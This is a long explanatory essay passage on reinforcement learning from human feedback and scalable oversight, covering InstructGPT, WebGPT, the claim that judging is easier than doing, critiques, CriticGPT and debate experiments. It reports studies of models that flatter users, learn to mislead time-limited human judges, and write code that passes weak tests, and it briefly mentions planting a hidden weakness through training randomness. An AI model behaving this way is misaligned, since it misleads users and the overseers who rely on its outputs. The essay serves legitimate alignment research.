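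Even on easy questions, the model could overapply the raters' standard. Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered at length that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, and suspected that their instructions had encouraged the hedging. Training on comparisons can teach a model a goal that is hard to define, but the model learns the goal that raters apply, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

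### Answers that come with sources

A false answer to a factual question can be as well written as a true one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser to make its answers easier to check. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, which it then used to write its answer. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers.

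Nakano and colleagues' best system used no reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate human demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred that answer to a human demonstrator's 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful. For the Reddit comparison they had removed the model's references, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and this made it harder for raters to tell which answer was true. They pointed out that judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

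With the references, a rater could read a few passages and see whether the answer followed from them. This is a mild form of assisted judging, because the model chose the passages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that divides the checking between a program and a person. The program confirms that a quotation appears word for word in the source, and the person decides whether it supports the answer. The paper reports a "dramatic improvement" from a reward model trained on those decisions, both when it chose among finished answers and when it served as the target for reinforcement learning. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low.

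DeepMind then used search in Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow writes a search query, a program sends it to Google, and the title and a fragment of a result go into the conversation before Sparrow replies. The person judging the reply can see the same fragment as evidence.

Sources reduce what a rater needs to know, but they don't remove the need for expertise. Suppose a model tells the man on warfarin to stop taking it for three days, and quotes a dental clinic's website that recommends this. The program finds the quote on the page, the rater correctly judges that it supports the answer, and the model gets a high reward. Neither has checked whether the clinic is right, whether its advice is out of date, or whether it applies to a man with a high risk of clots. A short quote might also leave out a warning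 in the next paragraph.

Training could make this worse, because a model that chooses its own evidence earns reward for finding a passage that convinces the rater. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to look for trustworthy references, but deciding which medical source to trust can take medical knowledge. They tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

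### Why a small amount of training raised large hopes

Training InstructGPT took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train the largest model on demonstrations and 60 to train the final version, together 1.8% of the pretraining total. They concluded that, for their customers' prompts, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model.

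Leike, who had led the work with Ryan Lowe, called the hundredfold result "absolutely wild" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, and wrote that even a fivefold one would have amazed him. By his count, the training used about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 reinforcement learning episodes, each a single attempt at a prompt. The comparison figure can't cover every pair in the rankings, because 33,000 rankings of at least four answers contain at least 198,000 pairs. He noted that people could have judged all 300,000 episodes. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six weeks for 40 contractors working full time.

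When he began working on preference training for simulated robots and games, he thought it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't really work. Its success on games, then on summaries and then on thousands of different requests gave him good reason to become more hopeful.

The training had also carried over to work that raters had not judged. The summarising model was trained on human feedback only for Reddit posts, but it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. If models learn to do what people ask in general, developers might not need someone to judge every hard task, which would support the intent claim in particular. But Ouyang and colleagues had not measured the effect on French or code, and nobody had shown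 that the training would carry over to tasks that raters could not judge at all.

The low cost depended on raters being able to judge answers quickly. The comparison with GPT-3 measured which answers raters preferred, so it does not show that the small model matched the large one in knowledge.

### Ability that the model already had

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had a limited capacity to teach anything new. The example about code fits this account, since GPT-3 also answered that question about half the time.

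*LIMA* (2023) turned the idea into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, and trained a model to imitate the answers, without comparisons or a reward model. According to an expert-annotated answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on AI systems that review scientific literature, people rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

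This is a striking result for 1,000 examples, but people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. The two systems were also pretrained differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of GPT-4's lead came from human feedback.

WebGPT provides more direct evidence that the imitation-trained model already had the ability. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from that model, raters preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model 68% of the time, even though picking answers cannot teach a model anything. After reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward, raters preferred the new model's answers to the imitation-trained model's only 58% of the time. Some of the advantage of picking probably came from visiting more websites over 64 attempts. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with summaries. At the same average reward, raters found the summaries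 that a reward model had picked from an imitation-trained model's attempts about as good as those produced by reinforcement learning.

Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments like LIMA show that simple methods can achieve some of the effect, but don't measure how much of it is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters have pointed to different measures: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, and how much a prompt can do by itself.

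The optimists welcomed latent ability, which Leike called an "alignment overhang". On this view, the critics of preference training had correctly described how it works. The experiments support the premise about fuzzy goals, because raters' choices did bring out answers that people recognised as better. They give much less support to the premise that training on human judgements raises skill.

On a hard task, someone also has to recognise when the model has succeeded. If one in 64 of a model's research plans is sound, the method works only if the rater, or a reward model trained on the rater's choices, can identify that plan.

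## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defended the premise that judging is easier than doing by comparing the two in formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research.

The modest version of the claim is that judging a piece of work takes less effort or skill than producing it, and the strong version is that people judge well enough to keep bad work out. In a discussion of one of his earlier posts, Leike wrote that if the strong version were true of alignment research, preference training without assistance should in principle be enough to build the first useful automated researcher. He thought it was probably false. In his view, judges could reject many good proposals, because a model can always write more, but they had to avoid accepting bad ones. His plan therefore relied on judges with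 AI help.

### Sudoku, football and smartphones

Leike's comparison with formal problems depends on P not being equal to NP, which most computer scientists believe. Roughly, P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. If the two differ, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Jason Wei later gave sudoku as an everyday example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, since a puzzle can take a long time to solve but anyone can check a finished grid.

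NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it isn't evidence that most problems have a quick check. The check is also a program, and where one exists it can supply the reward, which makes preference training unnecessary. People who check formal work by eye are less reliable than such a program. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, until one of them found the mistake.

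Leike argued that any sport worth watching is easier to judge than to play. The audience has to see who is ahead, while playing has to be hard enough to separate the best players from everyone else. But sports are a selected sample of tasks, because contests that nobody can follow do not attract spectators. A football score also records what has already happened, whereas someone rating advice about warfarin has to score it before anyone knows whether the patient bled or had a stroke.

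Buyers who couldn't build a phone can still compare two of them, including how pleasant each is to hold, by trying them or reading reviews by people who have. Leike named nutritional supplements as an exception, because finding out what is in them takes a laboratory, and many poor products are sold as a result. Medical advice is more like supplements, since a man on warfarin can tell whether an answer is clear and polite but not whether it is safe.

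The argument about jobs is indirect. Companies spend much less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If the assessments were worthless, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped assessments should do better than the rest. The argument shows at most that assessments contain some information. Unlike a rater comparing two answers, managers also see months of work and some of its consequences.

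### What 77% agreement amounts to

Leike's strongest numbers come from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet two committees made the same acceptance decision 77% of the time, which he called "an incredibly high agreement rate".

The figure comes from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by the conference's programme chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They sent each of 882 papers to two committees without telling either about the other. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195. The two sets disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. The following table is calculated from these totals, with the numbers that random decisions would produce in brackets.

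| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 (46) | 107 (160) |
| First committee rejects | 96 (149) | 580 (527) |

Two committees that decided at random would often agree, because both would reject most papers. If each accepts a share p of the papers, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so chance agreement was 0.227² + 0.773², or 64.9%. (At an acceptance rate of 25%, as in the first run of the experiment in 2014, it would be 62.5%. The committees that year agreed on 74.1%.) The real committees of 2021 therefore covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

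(0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

A committee that rejected every paper unread would have agreed with a real one 77.3% of the time.

The two committees' decisions were still somewhat correlated. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time, compared with only 15% when the first rejected it.

After correcting for chance, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other more than the NeurIPS committees did, though Leike thought the committees' 77% compared well with the 70–80% agreement among OpenAI's raters. Two raters choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, so the contractors' 73% covers 46% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Papers near the borderline may explain part of the difference. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed committee members about papers that had divided the committees, and in 48% of the responses,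 members said that the paper could have gone either way. Some authors also replied only to the reviewers who had given their paper the higher scores, which may have increased disagreement.

Leike also wrote that committees "agree on accepting oral/spotlight-rated papers 94% of the time". Orals and spotlights are the papers chosen for the most prominent slots at the conference. The organisers' counts contradict the natural reading of this figure, which is that when one committee rates a paper this highly, the other almost always accepts it. The committees made 48 spotlight recommendations, and in 26 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. With orals included, the other committee accepted the paper in 28 of 54 cases, or 52%, according to the full paper, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

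The 94% is probably the rate at which the committees would agree if the conference accepted only orals and spotlights. One committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. They would therefore have disagreed on 48 of the 882 papers and agreed on the other 94.6%. Two committees that picked the same numbers of papers at random would agree on 94.1%.

The weak agreement at the top matters for preference training because this training pushes a model towards the outputs with the highest scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a much more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily.

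The modest version of the claim still holds after the correction, because reviewing takes so little time. Ten committees would need about 120 hours by Leike's estimate, roughly an eighth of the time it takes to write the paper. If their errors were independent, the average verdicts of two such groups would have a correlation of about 0.84.

As with lay raters, averaging does not remove errors that the reviewers share. Some disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, and both may well have missed such problems in other papers. The reviewers were also specialists, and most could have written a paper of the same kind. The experiment therefore provides evidence about work that takes a long time to produce, but little evidence about whether a rater without medical training can judge medical advice.

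### Signatures and ciphers

Leike gave two counterexamples himself. It is easier to write your signature than to decide whether a squiggle is your signature, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a file contains an encrypted picture of one. In each case the producer has something that the judge lacks, such as a practised hand or a secret key. Leike accepted that recursive reward modelling would not work well on such tasks, but his plan required only that alignment research not be one of them.

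His argument was that if nobody can judge alignment research, a person who solves the problem will not be able to convince anyone else, and research by people is in trouble too. One reader replied that people might be better at judging proposals from others trying to solve the problem than proposals from a model trained to get the highest possible score.

Commenters on Leike's earlier post also disagreed about whether it is easier to recognise a secure cipher than to invent one. Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that it is. Another commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, had taken about a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had put into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. Both could be right if judging takes little effort once a field has the expertise, but building that expertise takes a great deal. Alignment research is young, so it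 may still have to build it.

### Prime numbers and intuitions without evidence

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest system gives a long argument for a false conclusion. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, so a judge who waits for someone to point out the error will be misled.

Researchers illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Naming either factor would refute the claim, but no known method can find them in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. A statistical test can still show that the claim is false. One round of the Miller–Rabin test, for example, misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

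Leike replied that people can learn how such a test works and accept the result as evidence, so he did not consider this case a serious problem. He was more concerned about a model with a reliable intuition that it cannot explain. If the model wrote code that depended on a number being prime but could offer no evidence that it was, an AI assistant would point this out and people would discard the code, even if the number was prime. They might then have to run slower code or do the task themselves.

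If people reward only what a model can justify to them, the model gets no reward for correct insights that it cannot explain, and these might include some of its most valuable ones. Leike thought that alignment research could tolerate this loss, and his team had struggled to find a clean example of the problem in the models of 2022. The loss is more serious for the skill claim. Leike discussed a hypothetical system that designs drugs by predicting human biology in detail but cannot explain its predictions. People could run trials, but these would miss side effects that take many years to appear. He conceded that recursive reward modelling would work poorly there unless developers could safely train on real-world outcomes.

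### Outputs built to mislead

Most people who submit a paper or sell a phone are trying to make something reasonably good, but training favours whatever earns a high score, including work that only looks good. One commenter on Leike's earlier post illustrated this with rough numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a system that picks at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one, which is effectively zero.

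Christiano objected that this counting argument applies just as well to proposals written by people, and that it leaves out how good the reviewer is. He thought fooling the judge was "obviously easier" than doing good work in a short evaluation, but he expected good work to become the easier option quite quickly in a longer one where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, though less so in some fields than in others.

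Leike conceded that work designed to mislead may be a lot harder to judge, but he thought it might still be easier to judge than to produce. He noted that Go programs stronger than any person have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. He also described a way to plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the training code.

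Code is especially hard to judge if the reviewer can't run it. Programmers normally judge a program partly by what it does, but running an untrusted program is unsafe if it might break out of its test environment. Leike left open whether judging code without running it is still easier than writing it, and suggested that rewriting the program from scratch might be quicker than finding a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine from any program's code whether it will behave in a given way.

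Christiano responded to arguments of this type by saying that a reviewer does not have to deal with every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program is safe, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He added that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole but quite easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. Leike made the same argument for using AI to help find bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Another commenter replied that people could confirm and fix reported holes one at a time without ever learning whether any were left. The ease of confirming reported flaws does not by itself establish whether AI critics can find nearly all the important ones.

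### Wentworth's household goods

Poor judging can limit the result even when nobody intends to mislead. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay that builds on Leike's plan, begins with such evaluation problems, then turns to AI systems that work against people.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, illustrated the problem with the objects in his house. He thought that if he picked one at random, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that mattered to him and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to correct these flaws because buyers don't notice them.

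On this view, the limit on quality is the customer's ability to judge the work, not the producer's skill. A brilliant engineer whose customers don't know what to look for will improve only what those customers notice. Wentworth expected the same when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they do not understand well enough what they want or which details matter. He put "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about how easy it is to check solutions, though he still thought that delegating most alignment work might succeed.

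Christiano had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2022. Wentworth had argued that recognising good work is easy only in fields such as mathematics and physics, where people can formulate precisely what they are looking for. Christiano replied that people recognise a good formulation much more easily than they invent one. He accepted that "recognition is not trivial", but not that "recognition is as hard as generation". Elsewhere he listed fields in which he thought judging was much easier, including software, computer chips, physics and even philosophy. He attached conditions to several of these examples, such as that someone judging software should be able to use it, hear the programmer explain it and see good tests.

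Another commenter, who agreed with Christiano, wrote that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to this argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults, which it would not be for most people.

The two sides were largely defending different claims. Christiano's examples support the weaker claim, that judging is easier than doing, while Wentworth's count against the stronger claim, that people judge well enough to get what they want. Preference training depends on both. If judging is easier than doing, people's judgments give a model something to learn from, and refrigerators keep food cold even though most buyers know nothing about compressors. But a model that learns from poor judges will improve mainly in ways those judges can see. Its other qualities may stay the same, or get worse if they conflict with the visible ones. For example,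 an answer about warfarin might become clearer and more reassuring by leaving out a complicated warning.

### What raters miss

By September 2024, researchers had measured several ways an answer can get a higher rating without being better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording was one of them. Crowdworkers gave model outputs an overall score and marked specific errors, such as false statements, irrelevant material and contradictions. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively and collected the same judgements. Raters underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive text. The study also found preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive.

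Flattery can also sway people's judgements of answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear across four kinds of task. To see whether human judgements encouraged this, they labelled the answers in about 15,000 comparisons collected by Anthropic for qualities such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although it changed the probability of an answer being preferred by only a few percentage points.

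In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared well-written answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake. People usually preferred the correction. On the hardest misconceptions, however, they chose the answer that agreed with the user more than a third of the time, and Anthropic's reward model scored it higher almost half the time. The training signal therefore still favoured true answers overall, but less strongly as the misconceptions got harder.

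Later events and experiments support this finding. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality and put more trust in the models that gave them.

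The Hosking and Sharma studies mainly measured raters' preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training teaches a model to exploit raters' weaknesses in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used programming problems and questions about long reading passages, all with known correct answers, and gave human judges three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was right. After training, the models convinced the judges more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers about the passages, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests judges tried.

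This is what Christiano had predicted for short evaluations, but other researchers have disputed the experiment. In a 2025 review of the code, the AI researcher Micah Carroll and others attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They agreed that training on people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead them, and doubted only that this experiment had shown a model learning to do so. The evidence that raters reward confidence and flattery does not depend on that code, but it is much less certain how much extra damage training does when judges have only a few minutes.

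## Whether AI assistance lets people judge what they could not judge alone

Raters who work alone miss errors, so optimists proposed giving them help. Between 2021 and September 2024, researchers gave raters model-written summaries, critiques, a chatbot to question, or a pair of debaters. In most of these experiments, raters judged more accurately with the help. But for RLHF to extend to hard tasks, training on these better judgements must also produce a model that does the tasks better, and few researchers tested whether it does.

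### A book judged through its chapters

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each trained model helps people judge the next, harder task. OpenAI's work on summarising books shows the steps. A program cuts a novel of 120,000 tokens, close to the average length in the project, into about 200 passages of 600 tokens each. A rater reads one passage and compares two summaries of it, neither longer than 128 tokens. Ordinary preference training on these comparisons produces a model that summarises passages.

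That model now summarises every passage in the novel, and the program joins the summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages, which together cover about a chapter. The model writes two chapter summaries from the joined text. A rater reads the joined text, not the chapter, and picks the better summary. Those choices train the model further.

The novel now has about 20 chapter summaries. The program joins up to eight at a time into about three longer sections, and the model summarises each section in at most 384 tokens. A rater comparing two summaries of the whole novel therefore has at most 1,152 tokens to read, about a hundredth of the book.

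Raters saved time by judging each summary only against the text in front of them, but this let mistakes pass into later summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model had seen only that passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater comparing the chapter summary with the passage summaries would have to accept the same mistake. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong, but their models could not take in enough text for this. Omissions also accumulate. If each of the four rounds of summarising kept 90% of what matters, the final summary would keep about 66%.

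### What the books model learned from assisted judgements

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 of the most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were rated much higher. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

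The largest model did clearly better after training on comparisons than after training only to imitate people's summaries. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the imitation model's best-rated summary mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer. The comparison-trained model's best-rated summary covered the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but left out Obama's life before the presidency.

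Assisted judgements helped to train a better model on a task that takes too long to judge unaided. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the assistance, because the model trained on comparisons had also received far more data. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the single step of combining their summaries, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug.

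One of the suggested explanations is relevant to assisted judging. Raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they were given were less coherent. The summaries that assist raters get worse higher in the tree, and so do the judgements that depend on them, so training there too early means training on noisy judgements.

The project also tested whether collecting comparisons improves a model more than collecting the same number of extra demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to do in 2020. On single passages, 10,000 demonstrations followed by 10,000 comparisons gave a much better model than 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect. At half that scale, the two methods were about equal. However, the 2020 forecast by Stiennon and colleagues concerned tasks where demonstrations take great skill, whereas anyone fluent in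 English can summarise a page of fiction.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried helping people with AI-written critiques, which can be applied to almost any written answer. They trained large language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. They trained the models to imitate human examples, without reinforcement learning.

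They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Half of the people also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These people found about 50% more flaws than the other half. When the model had written the summary itself, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

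Assisted readers might have listed more criticisms only because they accepted invalid ones. To check this, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw in a summary and hide it as well as they could. Unaided readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and assisted readers found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged every criticism of their summaries, and considered 71% of those from assisted readers valid, compared with 73% of those from unaided readers. Assistance therefore led readers to make more valid criticisms, with almost the same error rate. Assisted readers still missed over half of the planted flaws, in texts that took people no more than about ten minutes to check.

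Larger models wrote more useful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. This was encouraging for the plan to let assistants improve along with the models they help supervise. A less encouraging measurement suggested that a model may be able to detect a bad answer without being able to write a critique that identifies the flaw, and a rater can use only the critique.

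To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question and then chose one of them in two different ways. The first choice used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person deciding whether each critique was valid and how serious it was. The difference in quality is

gap = Q(chosen by the model's estimate) − Q(chosen by its critiques)

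where Q is the average quality of the chosen answers. A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws it does not put into words. On the summaries the gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. It was also positive on a type of logic puzzle, but negative on addition and on reading comprehension, so it depends on the task. The model might not always have known what was wrong, either. It could have recognised the style of a careless writer and lowered its estimate for that reason.

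This is the practical version of Leike's earlier worry about intuitions, which concerned more advanced systems. If the gap stays constant, larger models will give raters better help but will still leave out some useful information.

The experiment also stopped short of preference training. The researchers had first tried to help people choose between two answers, the judgement a reward model learns from, but found that task harder to work with than finding flaws. They left training a model on the assisted evaluations as a next step. They did not know whether critiques would keep improving with model size once reinforcement learning was training the model to give answers that looked flawless.

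### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI returned to critiques with a harder subject, code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used preference training to produce CriticGPT, a model that comments on problems in code. On code with naturally occurring language-model errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

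The critic also found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks other than code, in ChatGPT training data that unaided human raters had marked as flawless. This is the most direct evidence from the period that assistance could have improved a real product's training data.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A rater who believes such a report marks down working code, a mistake the rater might not have made alone. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. They mainly threw out false alarms, and they will usually miss a bug that the critic misses. This role is useful but smaller than the one people have in Leike's plan.

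This project used reinforcement learning to train the critic. The published results do not include a programming model trained on the judgements of assisted contractors, so they do not show whether such a model would write better code.

### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, a year after Cotra proposed the idea. People without special training answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and could question a chatbot however they liked. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, where people lacked knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and here people lacked time because they had only five minutes per question. The results are average accuracies on 100 questions.

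| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot alone and closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. The participants worked out their own methods, and learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions so that the chatbot could not match its answer to earlier ones. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

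Several features of the experiment made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible on a task that no one can judge, although their accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves of the work. Each of the two sets had only five participants, and the researchers excluded the best one from each because both outperformed the chatbot on their own, so the results come from eight people.

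The effect on confidence matters more for training. With the chatbot, people's confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions and was wrong on about 16 of them. A reward model trained on these answers would learn the wrong ones as strongly as the correct ones.

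Anthropic thought it could probably use answers from such teams to improve the chatbot, if it had enough of them. It did not try this in this experiment, and the chatbot stayed the same throughout.

### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person who knows less than they do decides between them. If one debater lies, an equally capable opponent may expose the lie. So if lying is harder than refuting a lie, training debaters to win should train them to tell the truth.

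The first tests on realistic questions had negative results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about the QuALITY stories, and to pick out supporting quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. About a quarter of the judges who replied to a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

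A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals, because a real debate lets each side reply, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. It again found no benefit. Judges who had read both arguments and rebuttals were right 72% of the time, against 75% for judges with only the story and quotations, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy still did not improve when the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining if unsure. The researchers rated the arguments as good, so poor writing does not explain the result.

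Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the design. Their judges never saw the story. They could put questions to the debaters, most of whom came from New York University's debating team, and could prolong the debate as they wished. A judge who finished with probability p on the correct answer after t extra rounds scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge at 80% therefore gained from another round only if they could expect it to raise the probability of the right answer to about 83%. This kept judges from extending debates so long that they saw most of the story.

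In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate. They were right 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues described consultancy as a worst-case version of preference training, since a real assistant would not lie that often. Judges with an honest but fallible assistant might therefore have done just as well without a debate. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were equally accurate after debate and consultancy.

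By early 2024, debate was working with AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same stories, again hidden from the judges, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

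Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having them draft up to 16 arguments and letting another model choose the most convincing. In debates, this raised the judges' accuracy because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, where the model has no opponent, it lowered accuracy. Preference training also pushes a model towards whatever convinces the judge, so the result suggests that adding an opponent can make some of that pressure favour the truth. But picking the best of 16 drafts is mild pressure, and the researchers did not train the debaters.

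These results differ from the earlier failures partly because the judges had different access to the story. Judges who could search the story themselves gained from quotations but not from arguments. Judges with no access to the story gained a great deal from debate, and some of that gain must have come from the quotations the debaters supplied. The 60% in the table is for people who had seen none of the story.

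In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated the two situations by adding mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images to the reading tasks. The text was hidden from the judge in the reading tasks, while in the others the judge could see the whole problem but was less able to solve it. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate helped on the reading tasks but had mixed results on the others.

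The warfarin question is one of these less favourable tasks. Two debaters could quote genuine but conflicting clinical guidelines, and the rater would still have to work out which one applied to the patient.

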